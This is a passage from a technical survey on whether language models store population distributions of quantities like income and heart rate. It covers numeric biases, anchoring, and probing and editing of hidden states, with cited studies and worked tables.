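Nobody knows exactly which figures about incomes or heart rates were in a commercial model's training data. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on only numbers. They wrote the numbers from zero to two million in English words, such as "one hundred and nine", and drew training examples from distributions they chose. Each model had about 6.3 million parameters and was trained on a tenth as many examples as there were possible numbers.

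They compared the true probabilities q with the model's probabilities p using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x)), summed over all numbers x

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The table shows its estimated value early in training and at the end.

| Training distribution | Early KL | Final KL |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Linear (larger numbers more common) | 0.387 | 0.029 |
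| Wave repeating every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Binomial (narrow peak at one million) | 82.1 | 24.9 |
| Wave repeating every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |

The models learned the uniform and linear distributions well, including the probabilities of numbers they had never seen. The binomial's score is still high at the end, which the paper attributes to the measure's sensitivity to probabilities near zero. The plots show a close match around the peak, so the evidence is decent for the centre of the distribution but weak for its tails.

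The model did not reproduce the wave that repeats every three numbers. In that distribution, a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 is about 14 times as common as one that leaves a remainder of 2, but the model gave them similar probabilities. When the wave repeated every ten numbers, the last word of a number was enough to determine its place in the wave, since "twelve" and "thirty two" both indicate a final digit of 2, whereas no single word determines the remainder after division by 3.

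This experiment shows that training on next-word prediction can store a whole distribution in a model's weights. The distributions of heart rates and incomes are fairly smooth, so they should be closer to the cases that the models learned. But the training text of ordinary language models rarely includes thousands of individual heart rates from a representative sample of a population. It contains averages, advice and stories about unusual people, so a model could learn the distribution of numbers in that text perfectly and still be wrong about the population.

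Ranga and colleagues also found that their models gave too much probability to numbers whose names occur inside longer ones. With uniform training data, the model gave "one" much more than its equal share of probability, apparently because the word also appears in numbers such as "one hundred and nine". The probabilities of "one hundred", the numbers up to ten and the multiples of ten were also too high.

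Something similar could happen with incomes, because the text "50,000" also appears inside "150,000" and "250,000". If researchers estimated an income distribution from a model's token probabilities, they might find a spike at $50,000 that reflects how often those characters occur rather than how many households earn that amount. The study did not test this on real quantities or on numbers written in digits.

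### Familiar digits and round numbers

Small digits are more common than large ones in ordinary text. Benford's law, which describes many collections of real-world figures, gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

By this formula, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in a large collection of training text. They gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits, and in Mistral-7B's wrong answers the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small.

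The bias therefore seems strongest where a model is unsure, which is also where it would distort an elicited distribution most. A model with a vague idea of how common high incomes are might put too many households just above $100,000 and too few just below. For resting heart rates, every plausible value that starts with 1 is at least 100 beats per minute, so a preference for that digit would exaggerate the upper tail.

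Whether models favour or avoid round numbers depends on the task. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, found that when models had no web access, 89% to 100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of five. With web search, the share was still 63% to 69% for the GPT-5.4 models.

When the prompt asks for a random number, the habit reverses. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that open models give to each integer in a range. For numbers from 1 to 100, base models chose multiples of ten roughly as often as a uniform random choice would, while instruction-tuned models almost never chose them. Ansari found no similar avoidance in the psychology papers the study cites on how people choose numbers. But *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) describes a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people in which multiples of ten were the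 least popular choices. The tuned models may be imitating what people think a random number looks like. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, traced how a model processes such preferences but leave open how they arise in training.

A preference for round numbers could distort a heart-rate distribution. Suppose a model has stored a normal curve with the Fitbit users' mean of 65.5 and SD of 7.7, but triples the probability of every multiple of ten (a factor invented for illustration).

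| | Stored curve | With multiples of ten tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| Standard deviation | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Probability of exactly 60 | 4% | 10% |
| Percentile of 59 | 22 | 19 |
| Percentile of 60 | 26 | 29 |

The mean and SD hardly change, because the extra probability at 60 and 70 offsets the extra at 50 and 80. A researcher who checked only those two would miss the distortion. A request for "a random adult's heart rate" might create the opposite distortion, with gaps at 60 and 70, so the same stored curve could look different depending on how the question is worded.

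### Numbers in the question

A percentile question always contains a number, which can influence the answer. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found the same effect in language models. Asking the models to reason reduced it more than any other remedy but did not remove it.

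Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measures anchoring by asking about the same quantity after a high number and after a low one:

anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For example, if a model estimated the average resting heart rate at 70 after seeing 98, and at 62 after seeing 44, the index would be 0.15. (These estimates are illustrative.)

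Suppose a model has stored the Fitbit curve and is asked for the percentile of 80 beats per minute. The correct answer is the 97th percentile. If the 80 in the question raised the model's estimate of the average from 65.5 to 67.5, roughly the shift an index of 0.15 implies, the model would answer 95. A low value in the question would lower the estimate instead. Both shifts would move the answer towards 50, so the model would seem to have stored too wide a distribution even though the stored curve was correct.

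Results on newer models are mixed. Jhang cites work in which larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible to anchors, and other work in which stronger GPT models still followed anchors after being told to ignore them. According to research summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a model can resist an anchor when it is confidently wrong and follow one when it is accurate but unsure. A model whose answer shifts may therefore still have the right figure.

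### Four income figures joined by straight lines

A model without any of these habits could still pass for one with a stored distribution if it remembered a few percentiles. Take four of the published figures for American household income in 2018: 10.2% of households were below $15,000, half were below $63,179, 84.5% were below $150,000 and 95% were below $248,728. A model could estimate any income between these points by drawing straight lines. For $75,000, the calculation is

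50 + 34.5 × (75,000 − 63,179) / (150,000 − 63,179) = 54.7

The table compares this method with three Census Bureau figures that it doesn't use.

| Household income | Straight-line percentile | Published percentile |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 39.1 | 39.9 |
| $75,000 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| $200,000 | 89.8 | 91.5 |

The average error is 1.6 points, far better than any model's score on the finance questions in the 2024 percentile study. The answers are also perfectly consistent, since they always rise with income and the 54.7th percentile would convert back to $75,000. Accuracy and consistency on ordinary values are therefore not enough to show that a model has stored the shape of a distribution.

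However, all three estimates are too low, because incomes become less common as they rise, while a straight line spreads households evenly between landmarks. This is more obvious in questions about ranges. Between the median and $150,000, the method puts 4.0% of households in every $10,000 band. The published figures imply an average of 6.9% per band between $50,000 and $75,000, and 3.7% between $75,000 and $150,000.

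The method fails badly in the upper tail. If the model extends its last line, it reaches 100% at about $296,000, which implies that no American household earns more than that. Remembering where the top 1% begins would only move this false maximum higher. A model with a stored curve should at least have an upper tail, though it could be inaccurate.

Models are also weak on subgroups with no published figures. For example, a group of households might have a median income of $80,000 and a 95th percentile of $180,000 (invented figures). A model that had stored only the median for this group might scale up its four national figures to match. It would then estimate that 19% of the group earned more than $180,000, instead of 5%. A model that had stored the full national distribution but nothing about the group's spread could make the same mistake. The error therefore shows that a model lacks information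 about the group's distribution, but not that it interpolates between stored figures.

Changing the units tests whether the remembered figures are tied to their usual wording. An income of $70,000 a year is about $5,833 a month. A model that compared 5,833 directly with its yearly figures would put the household at around the 4th percentile, unless it multiplied by 12 first. Converting a heart rate to the time between beats is less familiar. At 75 beats per minute, that time averages 800 milliseconds, and because faster hearts have shorter intervals, the 89th percentile for heart rate becomes the 11th for the interval. A model that could recite heart-rate figures but not use them would probably get this wrong. A model that could convert the interval back to beats per minute would get it right, whether it then used a stored curve or a few landmark values.

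## What probes recover from hidden states

All the tests so far depend on what a model writes or on the probabilities it gives to the next token. A model could have information that it fails to express in either way. GPT-4o, for example, could state a 70/30 split correctly but choose the same option in every call. Researchers can bypass the written answer by training a probe on the model's hidden states. Probes have recovered economic figures for thousands of places, and also the spread of a model's own numerical predictions. Neither is the distribution of a quantity across a population, and a probe can succeed for reasons largely unrelated to what the language model has stored.

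### Training and testing a regression probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states contain the unemployment rate of each American county. She runs the model once for each county, on a prompt that names it, and saves the hidden state of the last token at one layer. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. She then takes the official unemployment rates of some of the counties, which serve as labels, and fits a formula:

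predicted rate = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The h's are the numbers in the hidden state. The w's and b are the probe's parameters, and fitting them does not change the language model.

A formula with this many weights can fit almost anything. Four fifths of America's 3,142 counties is about 2,500, fewer than the number of weights, so some choice of weights would reproduce every label exactly even if the hidden states were random numbers. Ridge regression limits this by penalising large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

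Σ (true rate − predicted rate)² + λ × Σ w²

where a larger λ keeps the weights smaller. The researcher then has to test the probe on counties outside the training set, because a good fit to the training labels proves nothing.

Two common scores for probes are R² and Spearman's rank correlation. R² is the fraction by which the probe reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are only as good as predicting the average, and negative if they are worse. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the predictions with the true order, and is 1 if they match.

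Most researchers prefer a linear formula like this one to a neural network because, as *How Much is Left?* (2026) explains, a linear probe can't compute its target from weak features. A neural network might combine several such features in the hidden state into an answer that the language model never computed.

### Facts about counties and firms

In the most relevant study, *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They trained a ridge regression on the last token's hidden state at layer 25 of 32, and compared the regression's predictions with the figures the model generated when it completed the sentences.

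Their two largest datasets cover nine variables for 3,142 US counties and nine for 1,986 listed US firms. They split each dataset into five parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four. They put all of a state's counties in the same part, so a probe tested on a Californian county had not been trained on any other county in California. The table gives the rank correlation with the true figures for some of the variables.

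| Variable | Probe | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counties: population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Counties: unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Counties: income per person | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Counties: GDP per person | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Counties: mortgages 90 or more days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Counties: businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Firms: total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Firms: return on assets | 0.69 | 0.45 |
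| Firms: cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Firms: price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The probe's rank correlation was higher by about 0.16 on average across the county and firm variables, for both Llama 3 8B and the 70B version. The gap was wider for two smaller models.

The written answers did best on widely published statistics. Llama 3 8B wrote the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, which the probe never did. The written answers were also more accurate than the probe on life expectancy and unemployment in European Union regions. The probe's advantage was greatest on rarely quoted figures, such as the number of businesses per 100,000 residents, where the written answers were almost unrelated to the true values.

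On every county variable plotted except population, the written answers clustered on a few values, while the probe's predictions were spread out. Clustering alone can have little effect on a rank correlation. If a model sorted the counties perfectly into five equal groups and gave each group one value, the correlation would still be 0.98. But if it gave four fifths of the counties the same value, the correlation could not exceed 0.70, even with perfect sorting. The clusters in the written answers must therefore have been very uneven in size, contained many misplaced counties, or both.

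Longer reasoning did not reliably close the gap between a model's answers and a probe's estimates. Buckmann and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from, on 500 counties or firms per variable. The reasoning model wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5. It did much better on the three county variables where Qwen 2.5 did worst, but it did not improve consistently overall, and a probe on Qwen 2.5 beat both models on most variables.

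One of the reasoning model's answers resembles interpolation from reference figures. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it first put the national rate at around 3–4% and later at around 1.8%. It then suggested that New Jersey's rate might be slightly above the national rate, and Atlantic County's slightly above New Jersey's. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached an answer, but the method described here requires neither a stored figure for the county nor a stored distribution.

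The paper's title also includes the claim that language models "know more than they say". The comparison behind that claim is somewhat uneven, since the probe learned from true values and the model had none in its prompt. However, when Buckmann and colleagues added five solved examples to the prompt, the model's answers were less accurate on average than with the unfinished sentence alone. With only 50 labelled examples, the probe beat the written answers on nearly all variables in all five of their datasets. Fifty examples are too few to teach a probe how poverty varies across American counties, so most of the information about individual counties must have come from the hidden states. The prompt contained only the county's name, the variable and the year, so the information in the hidden states must have come from the model's weights.

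*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a study of truthfulness, has the subtitle "Mostly Not". The two conclusions can both be right, because judging whether a statement is true differs from estimating an obscure statistic. Written answers may also have improved since Llama 3. Researchers outside the leading companies can't easily check this on the best models, whose developers don't give access to hidden states.

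### Learning without labels

If hidden states encoded all quantities in the same way, a probe trained on some variables should work on others. Buckmann and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network, on the true values of all but one of the variables in a dataset, then tested it on the one left out. It usually did worse than the language model's written answers. A probe trained on unemployment in Britain and Europe also did worse on average at predicting unemployment in America.

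They then added the model's own written answers for the missing variable to the training data, as if they were true. The network now beat those written answers almost every time, by 7.2 points on average, without seeing any true values of the variable it was predicting. A plausible explanation is that errors in the written answers partly cancel out. If Llama 3 writes a figure that is too high for one poor county and too low for another, a network that fits both will learn what the hidden states of poor counties have in common. The true values of related variables, such as income, would help.

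This is the study's best evidence that the hidden states contain usable information about a variable, because the researchers did not supply its values. But before training, they rescaled every variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the result concerns the relative positions of counties. It can't show that the model has stored a variable's average or spread across counties.

### From county figures to a distribution

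The ordinary probe has the same limitation, although it predicts actual percentages and dollar amounts, because it gets the centre of the distribution from its training labels. If the hidden states were random noise, ridge regression would shrink the weights towards zero and predict the average of those labels for every county. The predictions would be close to the national average of the county rates even though they contained no information from the language model.

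The spread of the predictions also depends on how well the probe works. For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the SD of the predictions is the true SD multiplied by the correlation between predictions and truth, at least in the training data. With a correlation of 0.7, the predictions have 70% of the true spread. If the variable is roughly normal, a county at the true 95th percentile, 1.645 SDs above the mean, would appear to be 1.645 / 0.7 = 2.35 SDs above it, at the 99th percentile, in a distribution built from the predictions. A ridge penalty usually narrows the predictions further. Rank correlation, the score that Buckmann and colleagues mainly report, does not measure this narrowing.

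Even a perfect probe would recover only facts about individual counties, not a representation of how the quantity varies across them. To say what percentage of counties have unemployment below 5%, a model that had stored 3,142 separate rates would have to retrieve them all and compare each with 5%, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model can do this while processing a short question. It's also possible to know the distribution without the separate facts, as most people do who know that a typical resting heart rate is between 50 and 80 but couldn't give the heart rate of a single neighbour.

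A distribution across counties also differs from a distribution across people. It gives Los Angeles County, with about ten million residents, the same weight as a county with a few hundred. If every county had the same average income, the distribution across counties would have no spread, although individual incomes could still range from nothing to millions. The study shows that models store a large amount of quantitative information that their answers don't reveal, but it doesn't establish whether any of that information takes the form of a distribution.

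### The spread of a model's own predictions

Researchers can also train a probe to predict a whole distribution directly. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B comma-separated series of numbers and sampled the next number 100 times per series to estimate the model's predictive distribution. They tested whether a probe could recover that distribution from the hidden states before the model wrote any digits.

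Llama-2-7B writes numbers one digit at a time, which makes it harder for a probe to recover a number's size from the hidden state. A number that starts with 3 could be 3, 34 or 3,450, so the probe has to detect a size that won't be clear from the output until several tokens later.

The numbers also ranged from thousandths to thousands, so a probe trained with ordinary squared error would be fitted almost entirely to the large ones. A 1% error on 10,000 gives a squared error of 10,000, while a 100% error on 1 gives a squared error of 1. Piskorz and colleagues avoided this by splitting each number into an order of magnitude and a scaled value, so that 3,450, or 3.45 × 10³, becomes 3 and 3.45. One small neural network predicts the magnitude and another the scaled value. Both take the last token's hidden states from the model's final eight layers as input.

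The first network predicted the magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time. On series with values between −1 and 1, the combined probe predicted the average of the model's answers with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series.

To recover the spread, they trained a similar probe to predict quantiles. Its training used the pinball loss, which charges a different price for guessing too low than for guessing too high. For a quantile level τ, a predicted quantile q and a sampled answer y,

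loss = max(τ × (y − q), (1 − τ) × (q − y))

With τ = 0.9, a sample 10 above the prediction adds 9 to the loss, and a sample 10 below it adds 1. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the prediction until about nine samples lie below it for every one above. The table shows the loss for three predictions of the 0.9 quantile when the model's ten answers are the whole numbers from 61 to 70.

| Predicted quantile | Total loss from lower samples | Total loss from higher samples | Average loss |
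|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 1.45 |
| 69 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 75 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.95 |

The best prediction is 69, with nine of the ten answers at or below it. Any value from 69 to 70 does equally well, because ten samples don't determine the quantile exactly. The probe can therefore learn quantiles from individual samples without assuming a normal distribution or any other particular shape.

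Piskorz and colleagues used seven quantile levels: 0.025, 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.975. The gap between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles is the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. The probe's estimates of this range closely tracked the range in the model's samples. The probe's 90% intervals, from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile, contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the samples, depending on the scale of the numbers.

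Those results came from artificial series such as sine waves with added noise. The study also included about 45,000 sequences from 31 real datasets, including air passengers and US births. When the probe's training data included other sequences from the same datasets, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's answers. That share fell to 82.1% for datasets missing from the training data, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. The probe seems to detect something general about how the model represents numbers, but it doesn't transfer reliably to new kinds of data.

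This experiment comes closer than any other on hidden states to recovering centre, spread and shape together. But the distribution it recovers describes the model's uncertainty about the next number in a series in the prompt. If the prompt lists one person's heart rates as 66, 64, 67 and 65, the model may predict that the next will be between 63 and 68. That range comes from the four numbers and would not show how heart rates vary between people. One of the real datasets does contain heart rates, but the prompts were only strings of numbers, with no label for what they measured.

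A quantile probe would also reproduce any distortion in the model's answers. If it were trained on the heights that models generated in Zhao and colleagues' study, it would recover a spread that was far too narrow, even though the prompt stated the correct standard deviation.

The results also leave some doubt about how much of the calculation the language model does before it writes. The hidden states contain information about the numbers in the prompt, and a neural network probe could itself learn that erratic series lead to varied answers. Piskorz and colleagues compared the probe's point predictions with simple guesses, such as the last value in the series. A network trained directly on the series, without the hidden states, would be a stronger baseline.

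### Labels, prompts and control tests

Researchers have developed several controls for results that come more from the probe or the prompt than from the language model. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) used four of them together in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*. They had a Gemma model write 270 introductions to academic articles, half as a British academic and half as a Chinese one. A linear probe then identified the nationality from the hidden states with 96.8% accuracy.

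To check whether the probe could have fitted any labels, they retrained it on 100 random shuffles of the nationalities. The real accuracy minus the shuffled accuracy is the probe's selectivity, a measure from Hewitt and Liang. They also trained a classifier on the words of the generated texts to see how much of the result they could get without hidden states. Finally, they trained the probe on one family of prompts and tested it on others.

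Shuffled labels are most useful when the same items occur in both the training and the test data. In a part-of-speech task, the word "dog" may appear hundreds of times in each, so a probe can memorise even an arbitrary label for it. A control task checks for this by giving every word a random label. If the probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the language model. In the county study, each county occurs only once per variable, and a probe can't predict a random number for a county outside its training set, so testing on unseen counties already serves most of the purpose of shuffling the labels.

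Shuffling can't reveal whether a probe's information comes from the prompt. In the nationality study, the prompt told the model which nationality to adopt. Jackson and colleagues excluded the prompt's tokens from their analysis, but the hidden state of every later token can still carry information from the prompt. A probe could therefore identify "Chinese" with high accuracy and high selectivity even if the model had stored nothing about how Chinese academics write. A probe would have the same problem on the prompts in which Paruchuri and colleagues stated a mean and an SD. Buckmann and colleagues avoided it because their prompts gave no figures about the place or firm.

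Holding out whole groups makes a test stricter. If a researcher assigns counties to training and test sets at random, a probe can do well by recognising "California" and predicting the Californian average. Holding out whole states prevents this, but the probe can still use regional averages. A probe trained without any Alabama counties may have learned typical figures for the Deep South from Mississippi and Georgia.

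Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that a result will extend to realistic data. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025) repeated a well-known experiment in which a probe distinguished true statements from false ones on topics it wasn't trained on. They reproduced its accuracy of about 83% for Llama 2 7B. But the false statements were made by random substitution, and many were absurd. When they switched to more realistic statements generated by language models, the probe had trouble generalising.

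### Word vectors and regional associations

Probes on static word vectors, an older technology, can produce many of the same results. A static word vector is a list of numbers for a word, calculated from how often other words appear near it in a large body of text. The list is the same in every sentence, and no network processes the prompt. If a probe on word vectors does as well as a probe on hidden states, the hidden states may contain nothing more than word associations.

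*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied this test to an influential result by Gurnee and Tegmark. They had trained linear probes on Llama-2's hidden states to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures, and described such representations as ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on their 39,585 places and 37,539 people, using word vectors instead of hidden states. He also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places or people that share a name. The table compares the results for the places and people that have an article vector.

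| Source of the vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median distance error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B hidden states | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B hidden states | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors predict coordinates as well as Pythia's hidden states do, measured by R², and predict years of death about as well as Llama-2's. Llama-2 is clearly better at locating places, but Barenholtz found that much of its advantage came from assigning them to the right country. Using the average position of a place's country as the prediction gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. After he removed everything in Llama-2's hidden states that a linear formula could predict from the country,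 a new probe's R² was no higher than 0.01. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only about 0.35.

Barenholtz's analysis of individual words shows where the information could come from. Names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and names of places further west had vectors closer to those of words associated with American universities. None of these words is a coordinate, but a probe trained on several thousand labels can learn which words go with which longitudes and use those associations to estimate a place's longitude.

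When whole continents were held out of the training data, probes on every kind of vector, including Llama-2's, did worse than predicting the average. This test is severe because a probe trained without any places in Oceania has to extrapolate to longitudes outside its training data, so failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a map. But the result does show that a high score on random test places isn't enough to establish that the model has one.

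Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why simple word counts produce such orderly structures. Their theory starts from a measure of association between two words, approximately

log(P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)))

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. The measure is 0 if the words meet as often as chance would predict, and 1.39 if they meet four times as often. For months, years and places, it depends mostly on how far apart the two are. January meets February more often than it meets June, and the same holds for any other months one and five apart.

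The researchers prove that word vectors learned from statistics with this symmetry must follow regular waves. Months form a circle and years form a curve, as they do in language models. A linear probe can recover a year or a map position by adding the waves, and each added wave makes the estimate more precise. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those between musical chords.

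The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often near December and "beach" near August. Similarly, a probe might be able to estimate what percentage of a county's mortgages are overdue even if no document in the training data gives the figure. The county's name may occur near words about factory closures or about golf courses, and the probe would learn from its labels how to turn this into a percentage.

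Buckmann and colleagues did not compare their probe with word vectors, so nobody knows how much of the probe's accuracy word vectors would reproduce. Barenholtz cites earlier work in which word vectors predicted the populations and GDP of countries and cities, which suggests they would reproduce some of it. Differences between states can't explain all of the probe's accuracy, because in most of the larger states it also ranked counties within the state better than the written answers did, for every variable the researchers could check except population. Word associations could still account for this, since a suburb, a mining district and a university town in the same state appear alongside different words.

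The word-vector objection is weaker against claims about what a model has stored than against claims that it has a model of the world. Associations learned in training are also stored in the weights, and they can support a decent estimate, but they don't provide the figure itself. A hidden state may indicate that a county is among the poorer ones without containing its median income, let alone how incomes vary among its residents. These probes also don't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

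### Probes trained on real-world distributions

No published study appears to have trained a probe on the mean and spread of quantities such as heart rate or income in human populations. The nearest precedent is *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, in which Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) studied objects. They noted that "dog" has no single correct mass, because breeds differ, so they trained linear probes to predict the whole distribution of an object's mass, length or price, divided into 12 ranges. They tested word vectors and two early language models, ELMo and BERT.

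One score was how often the probe put the most probability on the correct range. For mass, the probe was right 33% of the time with BERT and 36% with ELMo, compared with 26% with word vectors and 15% for a baseline that gave every object the average distribution of all objects. A second score measured how far probability would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one, so lower is better. Word vectors (0.082) did no better than the average distribution (0.076), but ELMo (0.061) and BERT (0.062) did better than both. This is some evidence that language models can carry more information about a quantity's distribution than word vectors do.

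But the ranges were wide, each covering about one order of magnitude. Nearly all resting heart rates would fall between 10 and 100, so such a probe couldn't distinguish an SD of 8 beats from an SD of 15. The "true" distributions also came from numbers that a program collected near each noun on the web. They describe the weights people mention for dogs, for example, which may differ from dogs' actual weights. Some of the spread came from words with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

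The closest work on human populations uses opinions. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied 169 American groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, using Pew surveys and the open model Mistral-7B. He first compared the groups without training a probe. For each pair of groups, he measured how much their survey answers and the model's internal states for them differed, then correlated the two differences. At the best locations in the model, the correlation reached 0.63, after corrections for searching more than a thousand locations. Because this method uses no labels, the agreement can't be something a probe learned.

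Part of the agreement came from similar group names, since "some college" resembles "college graduate" as a phrase as well as in opinions. For one location that did well across all kinds of group, Robbani subtracted the influence of the wording, and correlations between 0.35 and 0.59 remained for five of the six kinds. The remaining correlation for groups defined by race and religion was weaker and might be due to chance.

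He then trained a ridge probe to predict each group's distribution of answers to each question, leaving out one group at a time. For groups defined by age and party, the average distance from the survey was 0.300 for the model's own answers and 0.211 for the probe. A much simpler method, giving each group the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question, reduced the distance to 0.133. The probe's improvement over the model's answers therefore may not be another case of a model having more information than it expresses.

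The probe was also poor at telling the groups apart on individual questions. Its predictions correlated at only 0.02 to 0.07 with the true order of the groups, no better than the 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's written answers. A correlation above 0.8 was possible despite sampling noise in the surveys. Most of the probe's advantage must therefore have come from predicting how Americans in general answer each question, and its training labels already included other groups' answers to those questions.

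## What happens when the hidden state is changed

A probe can recover information that the language model never uses, because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden state as a shared memory that successive layers update. A number that an early layer writes there can persist to the last layer, even if no later layer reads it.

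Suppose a hidden state contained only two numbers, a and b, which both rise with the size of a town, and the model's answer depended only on a. A probe trained to predict town size could put all its weight on b and be just as accurate as one that used a. But changing b would not change the answer.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that language models often misjudge which of two numbers is larger even when a probe can read the correct answer from their hidden states. They tested seven open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on pairs in which one number was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, while probes on their hidden states were right 93% to 99% of the time. Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, although a probe could identify the larger one with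 96% accuracy.

For numbers in scientific notation, probes recover magnitude best from layers near the end of the model. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that too little processing remains after these layers for the model to compare the numbers, but they did not change any hidden states during a run to test this.

### Replacing and editing hidden states

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. In the standard version, a researcher asks the model for two people's birth years in separate runs. She saves a hidden state from the second run, then repeats the first run with the saved state swapped in at the same place and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model now answers the first question with the second person's birth year, the saved state contained information about that year and the later layers used it.

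Replacing a whole hidden state also brings over everything else in it, such as the second person's nationality. For a narrower test, the researcher can edit the state along a single direction:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × u

Here u is the direction of the edit, a fixed list of numbers, and α is the edit's strength. An edit in any direction might disturb the model if it is large enough, so *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares its edits with random edits of the same size.

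An edit can also change the answer by putting the model into a state it would never reach on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) investigates this possibility. A changed answer shows that later layers respond to a direction, but the model may not normally rely on it.

### Karl Popper's birth year

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) made the best-known edits to stored numerical facts. They studied four open models, which much better ones have since replaced, and six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they took 1,000 well-known people or places from the database Wikidata and asked the models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the hidden state of the name's last token, about 30% of the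 way through the layers.

They then used partial least squares regression to look for directions related to each property. This method combines the thousands of numbers in a hidden state into a few components that vary as closely as possible with a target, which here was the model's own answer rather than the true figure. A good fit therefore means the hidden state predicts the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The table gives the results for Llama 2 13B, whose hidden states contain 5,120 numbers.

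| Property | Best R² | Components needed for 95% of the best R² |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 6 |
| Population | 0.79 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 2 |

In all four models, two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the best fit. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the labels or replaced the hidden states with random vectors, they found no predictive components.

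Next, for each regression, they edited the hidden states of 100 people or places that they had not used to fit it. They applied each edit at five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name, because later layers can partly undo a change made in one place. They varied the edit's strength in 80 steps across the range seen in the training data. The table shows some of Llama 2 13B's answers about Popper, who was born in 1902, and Zittau, a German town. The strengths are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no edit.

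| Edit strength | Popper's birth year, component 1 | Popper's birth year, component 5 | Zittau's population, component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
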